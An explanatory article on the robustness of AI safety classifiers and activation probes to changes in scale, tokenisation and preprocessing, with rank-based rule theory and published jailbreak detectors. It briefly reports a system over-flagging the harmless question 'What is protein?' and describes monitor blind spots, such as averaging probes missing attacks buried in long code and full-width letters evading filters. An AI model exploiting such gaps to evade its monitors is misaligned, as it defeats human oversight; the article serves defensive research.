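# Robustness of safety classifiers to changes in input scale, tokenisation and preprocessing

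## How a safety classifier turns an input into a verdict

A safety classifier is a model or rule that scores content for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The content may be a user's prompt, a language model's response, an image, or the language model's internal state while it runs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides text moderation into prompt moderation, which determines whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation, which determines whether the response is unsafe given the prompt.

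When a classifier flags an input, the system may block the response, pass the conversation to a classifier that uses more compute, queue it for a human reviewer or move the user to a weaker model, depending on the company. False alarms therefore affect ordinary users. In June 2026, a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

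A safety classifier's verdict should depend only on the input's content, but it also depends on spacing, how software splits the text into tokens, and the scale of the numbers inside the model. Comparison-based classifiers use order relations as features (which of two values is larger, which of two reference examples is nearer). Their designers hope that harmless changes in scale, tokenisation or preprocessing will then leave the verdict unchanged. Whether this works depends a good deal on the stage of processing at which the change occurs.

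### The main kinds of classifier

The most familiar kind is a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples labelled harmful or harmless. To build one, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, replaced the layer that chooses the next word with a linear classification layer. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that is competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size on nine safety benchmarks and runs 16 times faster, though its sensitivity to harmless trigger words still needs fixing. Anthropic uses a larger one in production. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to help guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

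A language model can also act as a guard and write its verdict in words. The boundary with the previous kind is loose, since developers usually fine-tune these guards too. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard 3, which Meta tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, and WildGuard, which builds on Mistral 7B and checks prompts, responses and refusals. Fine-tuning is optional, however. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models a fixed detection prompt and parsed the answer. Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations since June 2026. According to company figures reported in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 picks up 78% of the conversations that a costlier classifier flags, with a 1% false-positive rate.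 The self-assessment marks conversations for later review but doesn't block them.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for one pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Their production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs a probe on every exchange and calls the fine-tuned classifier only when the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic in a trial from December 2025 to January 2026. Google also uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

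Image filters work on pixels. Companies detect known abuse material by matching a fingerprint of the image (a hash) against a list, but they need a classifier to detect new material. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation of a commercial filter for child sexual abuse material, software converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a classifier turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI released a filter in November 2026, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The filter's risk scores set the order in which human reviewers look at images. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the company's early internal tests suggested that reviewers could find roughly the same number of abusive images while reviewing 48% fewer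 images. Some newer guards cover both text and images, such as the model in *ProGuard* (2025), which labels either one or a mixture as safe or unsafe and names a category of harm.

### One prompt, from raw text to verdict

Suppose a user sends "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", an example attack prompt from Kramár and colleagues, to a model monitored by a probe. The prompt passes through several stages before anyone can act on a verdict, and each stage can introduce an incidental change. An incidental change is a change to the input or its processing that should not alter the correct label and that nobody chose in order to cause an error.

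The raw text arrives as a string of characters. Text pasted from a document may contain a trailing line break or a non-breaking space that no reader would notice.

The next step is Unicode clean-up. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and it often allows several ways to write what looks like the same text. For example, a user with a Japanese keyboard might type "SQL" in full-width letters. One standard clean-up procedure, NFKC, converts these to ordinary letters, while another, NFC, leaves them unchanged. A library update that swaps the procedures therefore changes the input to every later stage.

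The chat template then wraps the message in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, often with a system prompt in front. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same question becomes a different input each day.

A tokeniser splits the wrapped string into tokens, the units that the model processes. The same string can be split in many ways, and the canonical tokenisation is the one the tokeniser normally produces. A server that tokenises the template and the message separately and then joins the results can produce a different sequence where the two meet.

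The language model computes activations from the tokens, producing a vector of several thousand numbers for every token at each layer. Computers round these numbers, and the rounding depends on the numerical precision and on how many requests the server handles at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of 768 probes, found this rounding noise harmless to probes that read a fixed prompt.

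The probe now reduces the activations to a feature. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe multiplies each token's activation vector x_j by a learned weight vector w and averages over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The average makes length matter. Take ten tokens of harmful request that contribute +8 each. Alone they average 8. Put them among 990 tokens of harmless code that contribute −1 each, and the average falls to −0.91, although the request is still there and just as harmful. Something like this seems to have happened in the tests. The averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of attacks placed before, after or inside very long stretches of code. (The long set used different harmful requests, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison of the same prompts, but a gap of that size hardly needs one.)

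Using the largest token contribution instead of the average avoids the dilution, since the maximum in the example stays at 8. A more elaborate probe built on this idea missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but it flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. It probably has more false positives because each extra token adds another chance that the maximum will be large by accident.

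To turn the feature into a score, the probe adds a learned constant b and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Processing can also change between training and deployment at this step. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens, but deployed it with an exponential moving average because that requires storing only one number. This average weights recent tokens more heavily, so the deployed scores differ slightly from those the probe was trained to produce.

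The classifier turns the score into a decision by flagging the input if σ(f + b) exceeds a threshold τ. Kramár and colleagues chose τ to minimise a weighted sum of errors on a validation set, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks by 2. A different sample of ordinary traffic would probably have given a slightly different τ.

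The system issues its verdict last. For a streamed response, it issues several verdicts, because it checks the score repeatedly while the model writes. A server that checks every 32 tokens can miss a brief peak in the score that a server checking every token would catch.

### Magnitude rules and comparison rules

The threshold rule above is a magnitude rule, which compares a feature with a fixed number, as in "flag if feature A exceeds 2.5". A comparison rule compares two features with each other, as in "flag if feature A exceeds feature B". If A is 3.0 and B is 2.0, both rules flag the prompt. If the developer then updates the underlying model and all its activations shrink by a fifth, A becomes 2.4 and B becomes 1.6. The magnitude rule no longer flags the prompt, but the comparison rule still does.

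Activations have no natural unit. Training a language model does not fix whether a feature should run up to 3 or up to 300, so a threshold fitted to one version of the model can be meaningless on the next. A comparison rule needs no refitting as long as the drift affects both sides in the same way. If only A shrinks, say to 1.8, the comparison rule fails too. The next section derives exactly which changes leave the verdict of such a rule unchanged.

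Many ordinary classifiers depend only on which of two scores is larger at one threshold, but on the size of the scores at every other. McKenzie and colleagues prompted language models to judge a conversation by measuring the log-likelihoods of two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes (a) and one calling it low-stakes (b). They converted these into a probability that the conversation was high-stakes, e^a/(e^a + e^b). At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the conversation exactly when a exceeds b. At 0.9, a must exceed b by more than ln 9, about 2.2, so the scale of the scores matters too. For example, if a is −3.0 and b is −4.5, the probability is 0.82 and the conversation is not flagged. Doubling both numbers raises the probability to 0.95, which is enough for a flag, even though the order of a and b is unchanged.

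The same team also used ranks to decide which conversations to send to a larger model for a second score. They sorted all conversations by probe score and sent those nearest the median, because they did not trust the probe's raw values enough to treat 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty. Any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves this selection unchanged, but whether a conversation is selected now depends on which others are in the set. The team then averaged the larger model's score with the probe's, which they say assumes that the two scores are on comparable scales. A pipeline can easily use only the order of scores in one stage and their magnitudes in the next, and it is then no longer protected against rescaling from that later stage on.

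### Invariance, incidental change and adversarial perturbation

A classifier is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the input leaves the classifier's output unchanged. For a classifier g and a transformation T, this means that g(T(x)) = g(x) for every input x under consideration. A claim of invariance is meaningful only if it specifies the transformation, such as multiplying all features by the same positive number. Invariance does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that labels every input harmless is invariant to every transformation.

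An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses to make the classifier err while the content keeps its meaning or effect. The same edit can be incidental or adversarial. For example, full-width letters are incidental when they come from ordinary use of a Japanese keyboard, but adversarial when a user chooses them because they evade the filter. Incidental changes occur only as often as ordinary use produces them, so an error that affects one prompt in ten thousand may be tolerable. An adversary, however, searches for that prompt and sends it every time, so a low error rate under incidental changes is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. A proven invariance holds against both kinds of change, but only for the transformation covered by the proof, and an adversary can choose another.

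### Measuring a classifier: TPR, FPR and AUROC

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half.

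Take three harmful and four harmless prompts, and a classifier whose scores some software change later squares.

| Prompt | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Harmless 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Pairing each of the three harmful prompts with each of the four harmless ones gives 12 pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two of the three harmful prompts (a TPR of 67%) and one of the four harmless ones (an FPR of 25%).

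Squaring is a monotone transformation on positive numbers, meaning that it preserves their order. Each pair of scores is therefore ranked as before, and the AUROC is still 11/12. But with the threshold left at 0.5, the classifier now flags only Harmful 1. The TPR has dropped to 33% and the FPR to zero, and two of the seven verdicts have changed. The share of verdicts that change is the flip rate, which a later section uses to design tests. Moving the threshold to 0.25, the square of 0.5, would restore every verdict, but a developer who monitored only the AUROC would not see that the threshold needed to move.

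AUROC can also overstate a classifier's usefulness, because it weighs all pairs equally while a deployed system operates at one strict threshold. Researchers therefore usually report the TPR at a fixed FPR, which is the share of harmful inputs caught when the threshold allows a stated share of harmless inputs to be flagged. The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%, and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. Part of the gap between the probe's AUROC and its TPR may reflect harder test sets, since the two were measured on different data. The team concluded that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

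Even an FPR of 1% is high for a public service. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a classifier with that probe's rates would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the thresholds in their research comparisons so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A threshold this strict lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small drift in scale can multiply the false alarms or stop the classifier from flagging anything, even if the ranking of the inputs stays the same.

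## Deriving which changes a comparison rule can ignore

Much of the theory of comparison rules comes from cancer research. In the early 2000s, researchers hoped to classify tumours by gene expression, the amount of messenger RNA that cells make from each gene. A microarray, a chip covered with probes, measures this for thousands of genes at once. But the measurements also depend on the laboratory, the equipment and the software that processes the raw signal. Stafford and Brun call the effect of the user's choice of preprocessing enormous (*Three methods for optimization of cross-laboratory and cross-platform microarray expression data*, 2007).

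Changing the measuring equipment can make a classifier much less accurate. *Development and validation of a NanoString BASE47 bladder cancer gene classifier* describes 52 bladder tumour samples whose RNA the researchers measured with both RNA sequencing and NanoString's nCounter. They ran an existing classifier, which used expression values, on the sequencing data and treated its results as correct. On the NanoString values, the same classifier misclassified 24 of the 52 samples and assigned all but two to a single subtype.

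This made a rule that ignored scale look attractive. Such a rule also suited small studies, where a rule with many parameters could easily fit noise because there were typically tens of patients and thousands of genes.

### Top-scoring pairs, votes and ranks

Geman, D'Avignon and colleagues (2004), in *Classifying Gene Expression Profiles from Pairwise mRNA Comparisons*, proposed the top-scoring pair (TSP) classifier, whose verdict depends only on which of two genes has the higher expression in a sample. Write X_i for the value of feature i, and call the class to detect class 1 and the other one class 0. Every pair of features gets a score:

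s_ij = (share of class 1 with X_i < X_j) − (share of class 0 with X_i < X_j)

Training estimates this score for every pair and keeps the pair with the highest score. The classifier then labels a new sample 1 if X_i < X_j and 0 otherwise. For a safety classifier, the score is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If feature A is below feature B in 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, the pair scores 0.7.

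A single pair is a thin basis for a verdict, so Tan, Naiman and colleagues (2005), in *Simple decision rules for classifying human cancers from gene expression profiles*, let k pairs vote (k-TSP). With I(·) equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, the rule is:

flag if I(X_i1 < X_j1) + … + I(X_ik < X_jk) > k/2

No feature appears in more than one pair, and an odd k prevents a tied vote. *A simple and reproducible breast cancer prognostic test* gives a small example of how researchers choose the pairs. They started with 70 genes measured in 78 patients and found the pair whose order differed most consistently between patients whose cancer returned within five years and those whose cancer did not. They removed those two genes, searched the remaining 68 for the next pair, and continued in the same way.

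*Rank Discriminants for Predicting Phenotypes from RNA Expression* (Afsari, Braga-Neto and Geman, 2014) places both rules in a wider family, the rank-in-context classifiers. The context Θ is the set of features the classifier uses. The classifier ranks their values within one sample, computes a number g from the ranks, and flags the sample if g(X; Θ) > t. Training determines only the context, since the designer fixes g in advance. In k-TSP, g counts the votes. In the top-scoring median (TSM) rule, g is the difference between the median ranks of two groups of k features each.

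To choose k, Afsari and colleagues maximised a ratio that resembles a t-statistic:

τ = (mean of g in class 1 − mean of g in class 0) / √(variance of g in class 1 + variance of g in class 0)

An extra pair usually increases the numerator, but it raises τ only if the votes do not become too variable within each class.

A fixed rule can still overfit through the choice of features. The team searched 4,000 genes, which form about 8 million pairs. For two gastrointestinal cancers that doctors find hard to tell apart, the best pair sorted all but two of the 68 training samples correctly. When the team repeated the search with some samples held out, the single-pair rule had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 78% on those samples. A safety team that uses a few dozen jailbreaks to choose a pair from thousands of internal features should expect a similar drop.

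### One increasing function for all the values

Suppose we apply a strictly increasing function h to both values in a pair. If X_i < X_j, then h(X_i) < h(X_j) by definition. If X_i = X_j, then h(X_i) = h(X_j), and if X_i > X_j, then h(X_i) > h(X_j). So X_i < X_j holds after the transformation exactly when it held before, and the pair's vote does not change.

Anything the classifier computes only from such comparisons is unaffected by the same changes. A value's rank is one plus the number of smaller values in the context, so every rank stays the same, and so do g and the verdict at any threshold t. The threshold needs no adjustment, unlike in the earlier example of squared scores.

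The increasing function may differ from one input to the next. Many language models apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an activation vector from each of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation differ between tokens, but within one token every coordinate passes through the same increasing function, so the order of the coordinates doesn't change. The learned gain that usually follows can change the order, because it multiplies each coordinate by a separate number. Afsari and colleagues make the same point about quantile normalisation, a common step in microarray processing that forces every sample to have the same distribution of values.

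A k-pair vote tolerates even more changes, since the function can also differ from pair to pair. Suppose a model update doubles all activations in layer 10 and triples those in layer 20. Two features from the same layer keep their order, but a pair with one feature from each layer may not. The median rule compares features across both of its groups, so in general it needs one function for the whole context. A developer who expects layers to drift separately should therefore prefer votes between features of the same layer.

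A rule that averages values before comparing them withstands fewer changes. Suppose one group of features has the values (1, 1, 9), with a mean of 3.67, and another has (3, 3, 3), with a mean of 3. After a square root, the means are 1.67 and 1.73, so the second group is now higher. The medians keep their order, going from 1 and 3 to 1 and 1.73, because the median of an odd number of values is always one of those values. Means keep their order if the change only multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds the same constant. A rule that compares two token averages can therefore withstand a rescaled model, but perhaps not a nonlinear change in its activations.

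A strictly decreasing function reverses every comparison between unequal values. If a library starts returning losses instead of log-likelihoods, which differ only in sign, a pairwise classifier will give the opposite verdict on every input except ties.

The proof is so short partly because assuming that a strictly increasing function maps the old values to the new ones already amounts to assuming that the ranks did not change. For a single input, such a function exists exactly when the order of the values, including any ties, has stayed the same. The theorem is useful when a developer knows in advance that the function exists, for example because the code divides every value by the same positive number. A developer can't assume this for a new tokenisation, because it gives the model a different sequence to process and the activations may change in any way.

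### Separate gains and separate laboratories

Suppose a rule flags a prompt when feature A exceeds feature B, and the values are (3, 2). If an update halves A and leaves B unchanged, the values become (1.5, 2) and the rule no longer flags the prompt. The update applies an increasing function to each feature, but not the same function to both. For positive values, multiplying A by a and B by b preserves the order A > B only if A/B > b/a. Here A/B is 1.5, so b/a must be below 1.5, but halving A makes b/a equal to 2.

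Standardising features, as many pipelines do, can also cause this. It subtracts each feature's mean over a dataset and divides by that feature's standard deviation. If A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then (3, 2) becomes (1, 2), and B is now larger than A. Comparing standardised values can be sensible, but it is a different rule from comparing raw values, and its results can change whenever someone recomputes the means and standard deviations on new data.

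Measurements from different laboratories differ by more than a common scale. Sung, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-study integration of brain cancer transcriptomes reveals organ-level molecular signatures*, tested how well gene-pair classifiers carry over from one laboratory to another. They had five sets of glioblastoma samples from different studies, along with samples of five other brain cancers and normal brain tissue. Classifiers trained on one glioblastoma set recognised an average of 38% of the glioblastomas in the other four sets. Classifiers trained on four sets recognised an average of 83% of those in the fifth.

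Part of the gap comes from sample size, since two of the five sets had only 6 and 13 samples. The team therefore repeated the test with the three largest sets, using 50 glioblastoma samples in each training run. Training on samples from one laboratory gave 47%, while training on the same number from four laboratories gave 70%. The source of the samples also mattered a great deal, since two sets of 76 and 77 samples gave 87% and 56% when the team trained on each alone.

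These are poor results for rules that ignore scale, and the test was less demanding than a full change of measuring technology, because all the data came from one manufacturer's arrays and the team had reprocessed the raw files with a single pipeline. The remaining differences probably include gene-specific effects and real differences between groups of patients, and neither can be described by one increasing function applied to every gene. The test didn't include a magnitude-based classifier, so it cannot show whether pairs did better or worse than magnitudes. It does suggest that a safety team should draw its training examples from several models, templates and sources of traffic, even if its classifier uses only comparisons.

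### Decision trees and refitting

A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is feature A above 2.5?". Each test depends only on the order of two numbers, but one of them is a fixed threshold that doesn't change with the data. If every value of A is squared, an input of 2 becomes 4 and the test gives a different result. Anyone who knows the transformation can repair the tree by squaring the threshold too, since for positive numbers A > 2.5 exactly when A² > 6.25.

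Refitting the tree after applying an increasing function to the features also preserves how it splits the training data, as long as the algorithm breaks ties in the same way. A standard training algorithm sorts the training examples by each feature, tries a cut between each pair of neighbouring values, and keeps the cut that separates the labels best. An increasing function preserves the sorted order, so the algorithm has the same cuts to choose from and gives each the same quality. The result holds even if each feature has its own increasing function, a change that can alter the output of a pairwise rule.

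New inputs can still fall on the other side of the threshold after refitting. Suppose the best cut lies between training values of 1 and 4, and the algorithm puts the threshold halfway, at 2.5. An input of 2.7 is above it. Squaring changes the training values to 1 and 16 and the refitted threshold to 8.5, so the input, now 7.29, is below it. A refitted tree is therefore certain to classify an input as before only if the input lies outside the gaps between neighbouring training values. Refitting also requires labelled data from after the change, which a pairwise rule does not need.

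### Rounding and ties

Rounding to a whole number never reverses the order of two different values, but it can make them equal. For instance, 2.3 and 2.4 both become 2. The proof fails here because rounding is increasing but not strictly increasing.

The choice between < and ≤ in the comparison rule determines whether ties created by rounding cause missed attacks or false alarms. Suppose that a pair votes to flag when X_i < X_j. If X_i was smaller, rounding can produce a tie and remove the vote. If X_i was equal or larger, rounding leaves it equal or larger, so no new vote appears. Rounding can therefore only make the classifier lose detections. If the rule uses X_i ≤ X_j instead, rounding can only add flags.

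Ties are fairly common in neural networks. Some networks replace every negative activation with zero, so any two inactive features are exactly equal. Rounding can also create ties. The sigmoid function is strictly increasing mathematically, but bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, has gaps of about 0.004 between the numbers just below 1, so σ(10) and σ(12) both round to exactly 1. Developers can avoid this tie by comparing the inputs to the sigmoid instead.

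The discussion above concerns rounding of the final values. Rounding inside the model's calculations produces noise that can differ between features, so it can reverse the order of a close pair as well as tie it. The section on paired tests reports the measured size of that noise.

An odd number of pairs prevents tied votes between two classes, but tied values within a pair still need a convention. A designer could count a tied pair as half a vote or leave it out, but leaving out one pair makes an odd number even, so votes can tie again. With more than two classes, votes can tie even when the number of pairs is odd. *Selective analysis of cancer-cell intrinsic transcriptional traits defines novel clinically relevant subtypes* describes a k-TSP classifier of colorectal tumours that drops any pair whose genes a laboratory did not measure. If two subtypes then tie, it uses only the comparisons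 between those two, and if three or more tie, it leaves the tumour unassigned. A safety classifier can abstain in the same way, but someone still has to decide whether the system then answers the prompt.

### Distances to reference examples

Another kind of comparison rule stores labelled examples as vectors and finds those nearest to a new input. It might flag a prompt if the prompt's nearest neighbour is harmful, or if harmful examples rank high among its neighbours. Some published jailbreak detectors, described in the next section, use such ranks.

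The earlier proof applies to distances the classifier has already computed, so squaring them all, or converting them to similarities that fall as distance grows, does not change which neighbour is nearest. Changes to the vectors themselves need a separate argument. Multiplying every vector by the same positive number c multiplies every Euclidean distance by c, since ‖cq − ca‖ = c‖q − a‖, so the order of the neighbours stays the same.

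Multiplying only the query is different. This can easily happen in practice, because developers often compute the reference vectors once and store them. If they update the model later, each new query comes from the new model while the reference vectors still come from the old one. For a query q scaled by s and two reference vectors a and b:

‖sq − a‖² − ‖sq − b‖² = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² − 2s q·(a − b)

Only the last term on the right depends on s. For a very small query, the shorter reference vector is always nearer. As the query grows, its direction matters more. With reference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) and the query (0.4, 0.6), the difference is 2.8s − 8, so the nearest neighbour changes when s passes about 2.86. If both reference vectors have the same length, their squared lengths cancel and the sign no longer depends on s. Scaling the reference vectors to a common length therefore prevents the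 query's scale from changing which one is nearest.

Cosine similarity, q·a / (‖q‖‖a‖), also solves this problem because s cancels from the numerator and denominator, but it introduces another weakness. The table shows the effect of several changes to the same example, where reference vector A is initially (1, 0) and reference vector B is initially (0, 3).

| Change | Query | A | B | Nearer by Euclidean distance | Nearer by cosine |
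|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | A | B |
| Multiply everything by 5 | (2, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 15) | A | B |
| Multiply only the query by 5 | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | B | B |
| Add 2 to every first coordinate | (2.4, 0.6) | (3, 0) | (2, 3) | A | A |
| Multiply every first coordinate by 10 | (4, 0.6) | (10, 0) | (0, 3) | B | A |

Adding the same offset to every vector preserves their order by Euclidean distance but can reverse their order by cosine similarity, because cosine measures angles from the origin and the offset moves the vectors relative to it. Cosine is therefore the better choice if the scale is likely to drift, and Euclidean distance is better if a constant offset is likely. Scaling each coordinate by a different factor can reverse both orders. The two measures can also rank the same unchanged vectors differently, and their invariances can't show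 which ranking classifies the prompt correctly.

### Trends in entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a language model's next token it is H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero if one token has probability 1 and large if many tokens are plausible. A detector could check whether entropy rises or falls from one token to the next as the model writes. This comparison rule gives the same result in nats or bits, because converting from nats to bits divides every value by the same positive number.

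Changing the scale of the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, can affect the comparison. Dividing them all by a positive number T, the temperature, does not change which token is most likely, but it changes the entropies by different amounts for different distributions.

Suppose that at one step the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At the next step, one token has probability 0.9 and a hundred others have probability 0.001 each. The entropy of that distribution is 0.786 nats, so the trend is upward. At a temperature of 0.5, every probability is squared and then divided by the new total. The first two tokens are still equally likely, so the entropy at that step is still 0.693 nats. At the second step, the leading token now has almost all the probability and the entropy falls to about 0.002 nats, so the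 trend is steeply downward.

The reversal does not require such a large change. At a temperature of 0.97, the second entropy is already down to about 0.67. With β = 1/T and ℓ for the logits at temperature 1, the rate of change is

dH/dβ = −β Var(ℓ)

where the variance weights each token by its current probability. Two equal tokens have equal logits, so their variance is zero and their entropy does not move. The other distribution has a variance of about 4.2 at temperature 1, so its entropy drops quickly. Lowering the temperature never raises the entropy of any distribution, but that says nothing about the order of two distributions.

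Truncating the distribution has a similar effect. If an interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens and the detector rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the second entropy falls from 0.786 to about 0.16, again below 0.693. A developer therefore has to fix the temperature and the truncation before comparing entropies.

### What a comparison discards

The invariance proof also implies that every rank-based rule must classify two inputs the same way if one input's values are an increasing function of the other's, even if only one input is harmful. Suppose that a harmless chemistry question produces the values (1, 2) and a harmful one produces (10, 20). A magnitude rule with a threshold of 5 separates them, but no comparison of the two features can. If harm shows up mainly as a general rise in activation, a comparison rule discards the information that distinguishes harmful prompts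 from harmless ones. Adding a feature that stays near 5 on both prompts would help, because the rule could then compare the other features with it, but only as long as any drift in those features also affects this one.

Orders also carry little information. Ignoring ties, two values have only two possible orders and three have six. Six can still be enough for some tasks. *The ordering of expression among a few genes* (Lin, Afsari and colleagues, 2009) used the order of three genes' expression levels to detect tumours with BRCA1 mutations, and reported 94% accuracy in cross-validation on two combined studies.

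Afsari and colleagues concede that converting to ranks may lose a lot of information, particularly from precise measurements, but the average loss across their 21 datasets was small. In cross-validation, accuracy was 85.6% for a single pair, 90.1% for k-TSP and 89.9% for a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature's magnitude. The support vector machine used 100 genes, while k-TSP used 12.5 on average.

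The averages do not show how the results varied with sample size. On the twelve datasets with fewer than 100 samples, k-TSP was clearly better on four and the support vector machine on none. On the four datasets with more than 200 samples, the support vector machine was clearly better on three and k-TSP on none. Ignoring magnitudes plausibly helps when there is too little data to learn from them and hurts when there is enough. Four datasets are not many, but developers of safety classifiers often have thousands of labelled examples, so the larger datasets are probably the better guide for them.

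On harder tasks, the loss can be severe. *Top scoring pairs for feature selection in machine learning* compares k-TSP alone with a support vector machine trained on genes that k-TSP selected, for predicting how a cancer will develop. On one breast cancer dataset with 19 test cases, k-TSP alone had an error rate of 47.3%, little better than a coin toss, while the combination had 10.5%, or two errors. On a larger dataset the gap was much smaller, with 37.3% for k-TSP alone and 32.9% for the combination. The support vector machine also learned how much weight to give each gene, so magnitudes may not account for the whole improvement.

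As Afsari and colleagues note, a TSP classifier, which uses a single pair, has no score on which to set a threshold, so its user cannot trade missed cases against false alarms. Voting among several pairs helps only a little, because nine pairs can produce only ten different totals, from 0 to 9. If 0.5% of harmless prompts receive all nine votes, the only threshold that achieves an FPR of 0.1% is one that flags nothing. Public services need thresholds about that strict, so a vote among a few pairs is probably too coarse to use alone.

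A designer can also give up some invariance to keep some information about magnitude. Afsari and colleagues mention earlier cancer tests that used the ratio of two genes' expression. A rule that flags when A/B exceeds 4 gives the same result if both values are multiplied by the same factor, and unlike a plain comparison, it can distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. But some increasing functions do change its result. The values (6, 2) have a ratio of 3 and pass, but squaring them gives (36, 4), a ratio of 9, which the rule flags.

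## How published rank-based jailbreak detectors work

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training would normally make it refuse. In 2026, two research teams published jailbreak detectors that rank numbers taken from inside the model. One ranks the model's uncertainty at successive tokens of the prompt, and the other ranks stored example prompts by their distance from the new prompt. Both teams argue that ranks are more robust than magnitudes, but neither tested whether rescaling the model's activations or retokenising a prompt changes the detector's verdict on that prompt. Their argument therefore rests mainly on how well the detectors separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

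### Entropy trends along a prompt

A language model normally predicts the next token from its last layer. The logit lens is a technique for reading a prediction off an earlier layer. It multiplies the hidden state h_t, which is the activation vector at token t, by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model normally uses at the very end to produce one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used it to compute the entropy H_t of the predicted distribution p_t at each token, where:

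p_t = softmax(W_U h_t)

A prompt of T tokens gives n = T − 1 entropies, because the last position is left out. Three measures then check whether the entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt.

Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs whose later entropy is higher − pairs whose later entropy is lower) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the ranks of the entropies and their positions. If no two entropies are equal and d_t is the rank of H_t minus t, then:

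ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_t² / (n(n² − 1))

The monotone fraction is the share of the n − 1 steps between neighbouring tokens on which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. This direction, estimated separately for each model, was downward for Llama and Qwen3 but upward for Gemma.

For example, a prompt of five tokens might give entropies of 6, 3, 4 and 2.5 nats. Of the six pairs, only the one from 3 to 4 rises, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The ranks, counted from the smallest entropy, are 4, 2, 3 and 1. They differ from the positions by 3, 0, 0 and −3, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8. Two of the three steps go down, so the monotone fraction for Llama is 0.67. Doubling all four entropies changes none of these results, but it doubles the slope of a straight line fitted to the entropies, from −0.95 to −1.9 nats per token.

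The method needs no training beyond the choice of direction and adds only one matrix multiplication per token for each layer it reads. The team tried eight layers in each of three models and reported their main results for a layer about 69% of the way through, which had worked best on average. They used each feature on its own as a score. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. This gave six pairs of datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

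| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ, six pairs | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Spearman's ρ, six pairs | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| Monotone fraction, six pairs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, UltraChat and AdvBench only | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Mean entropy, UltraChat and AdvBench only | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |

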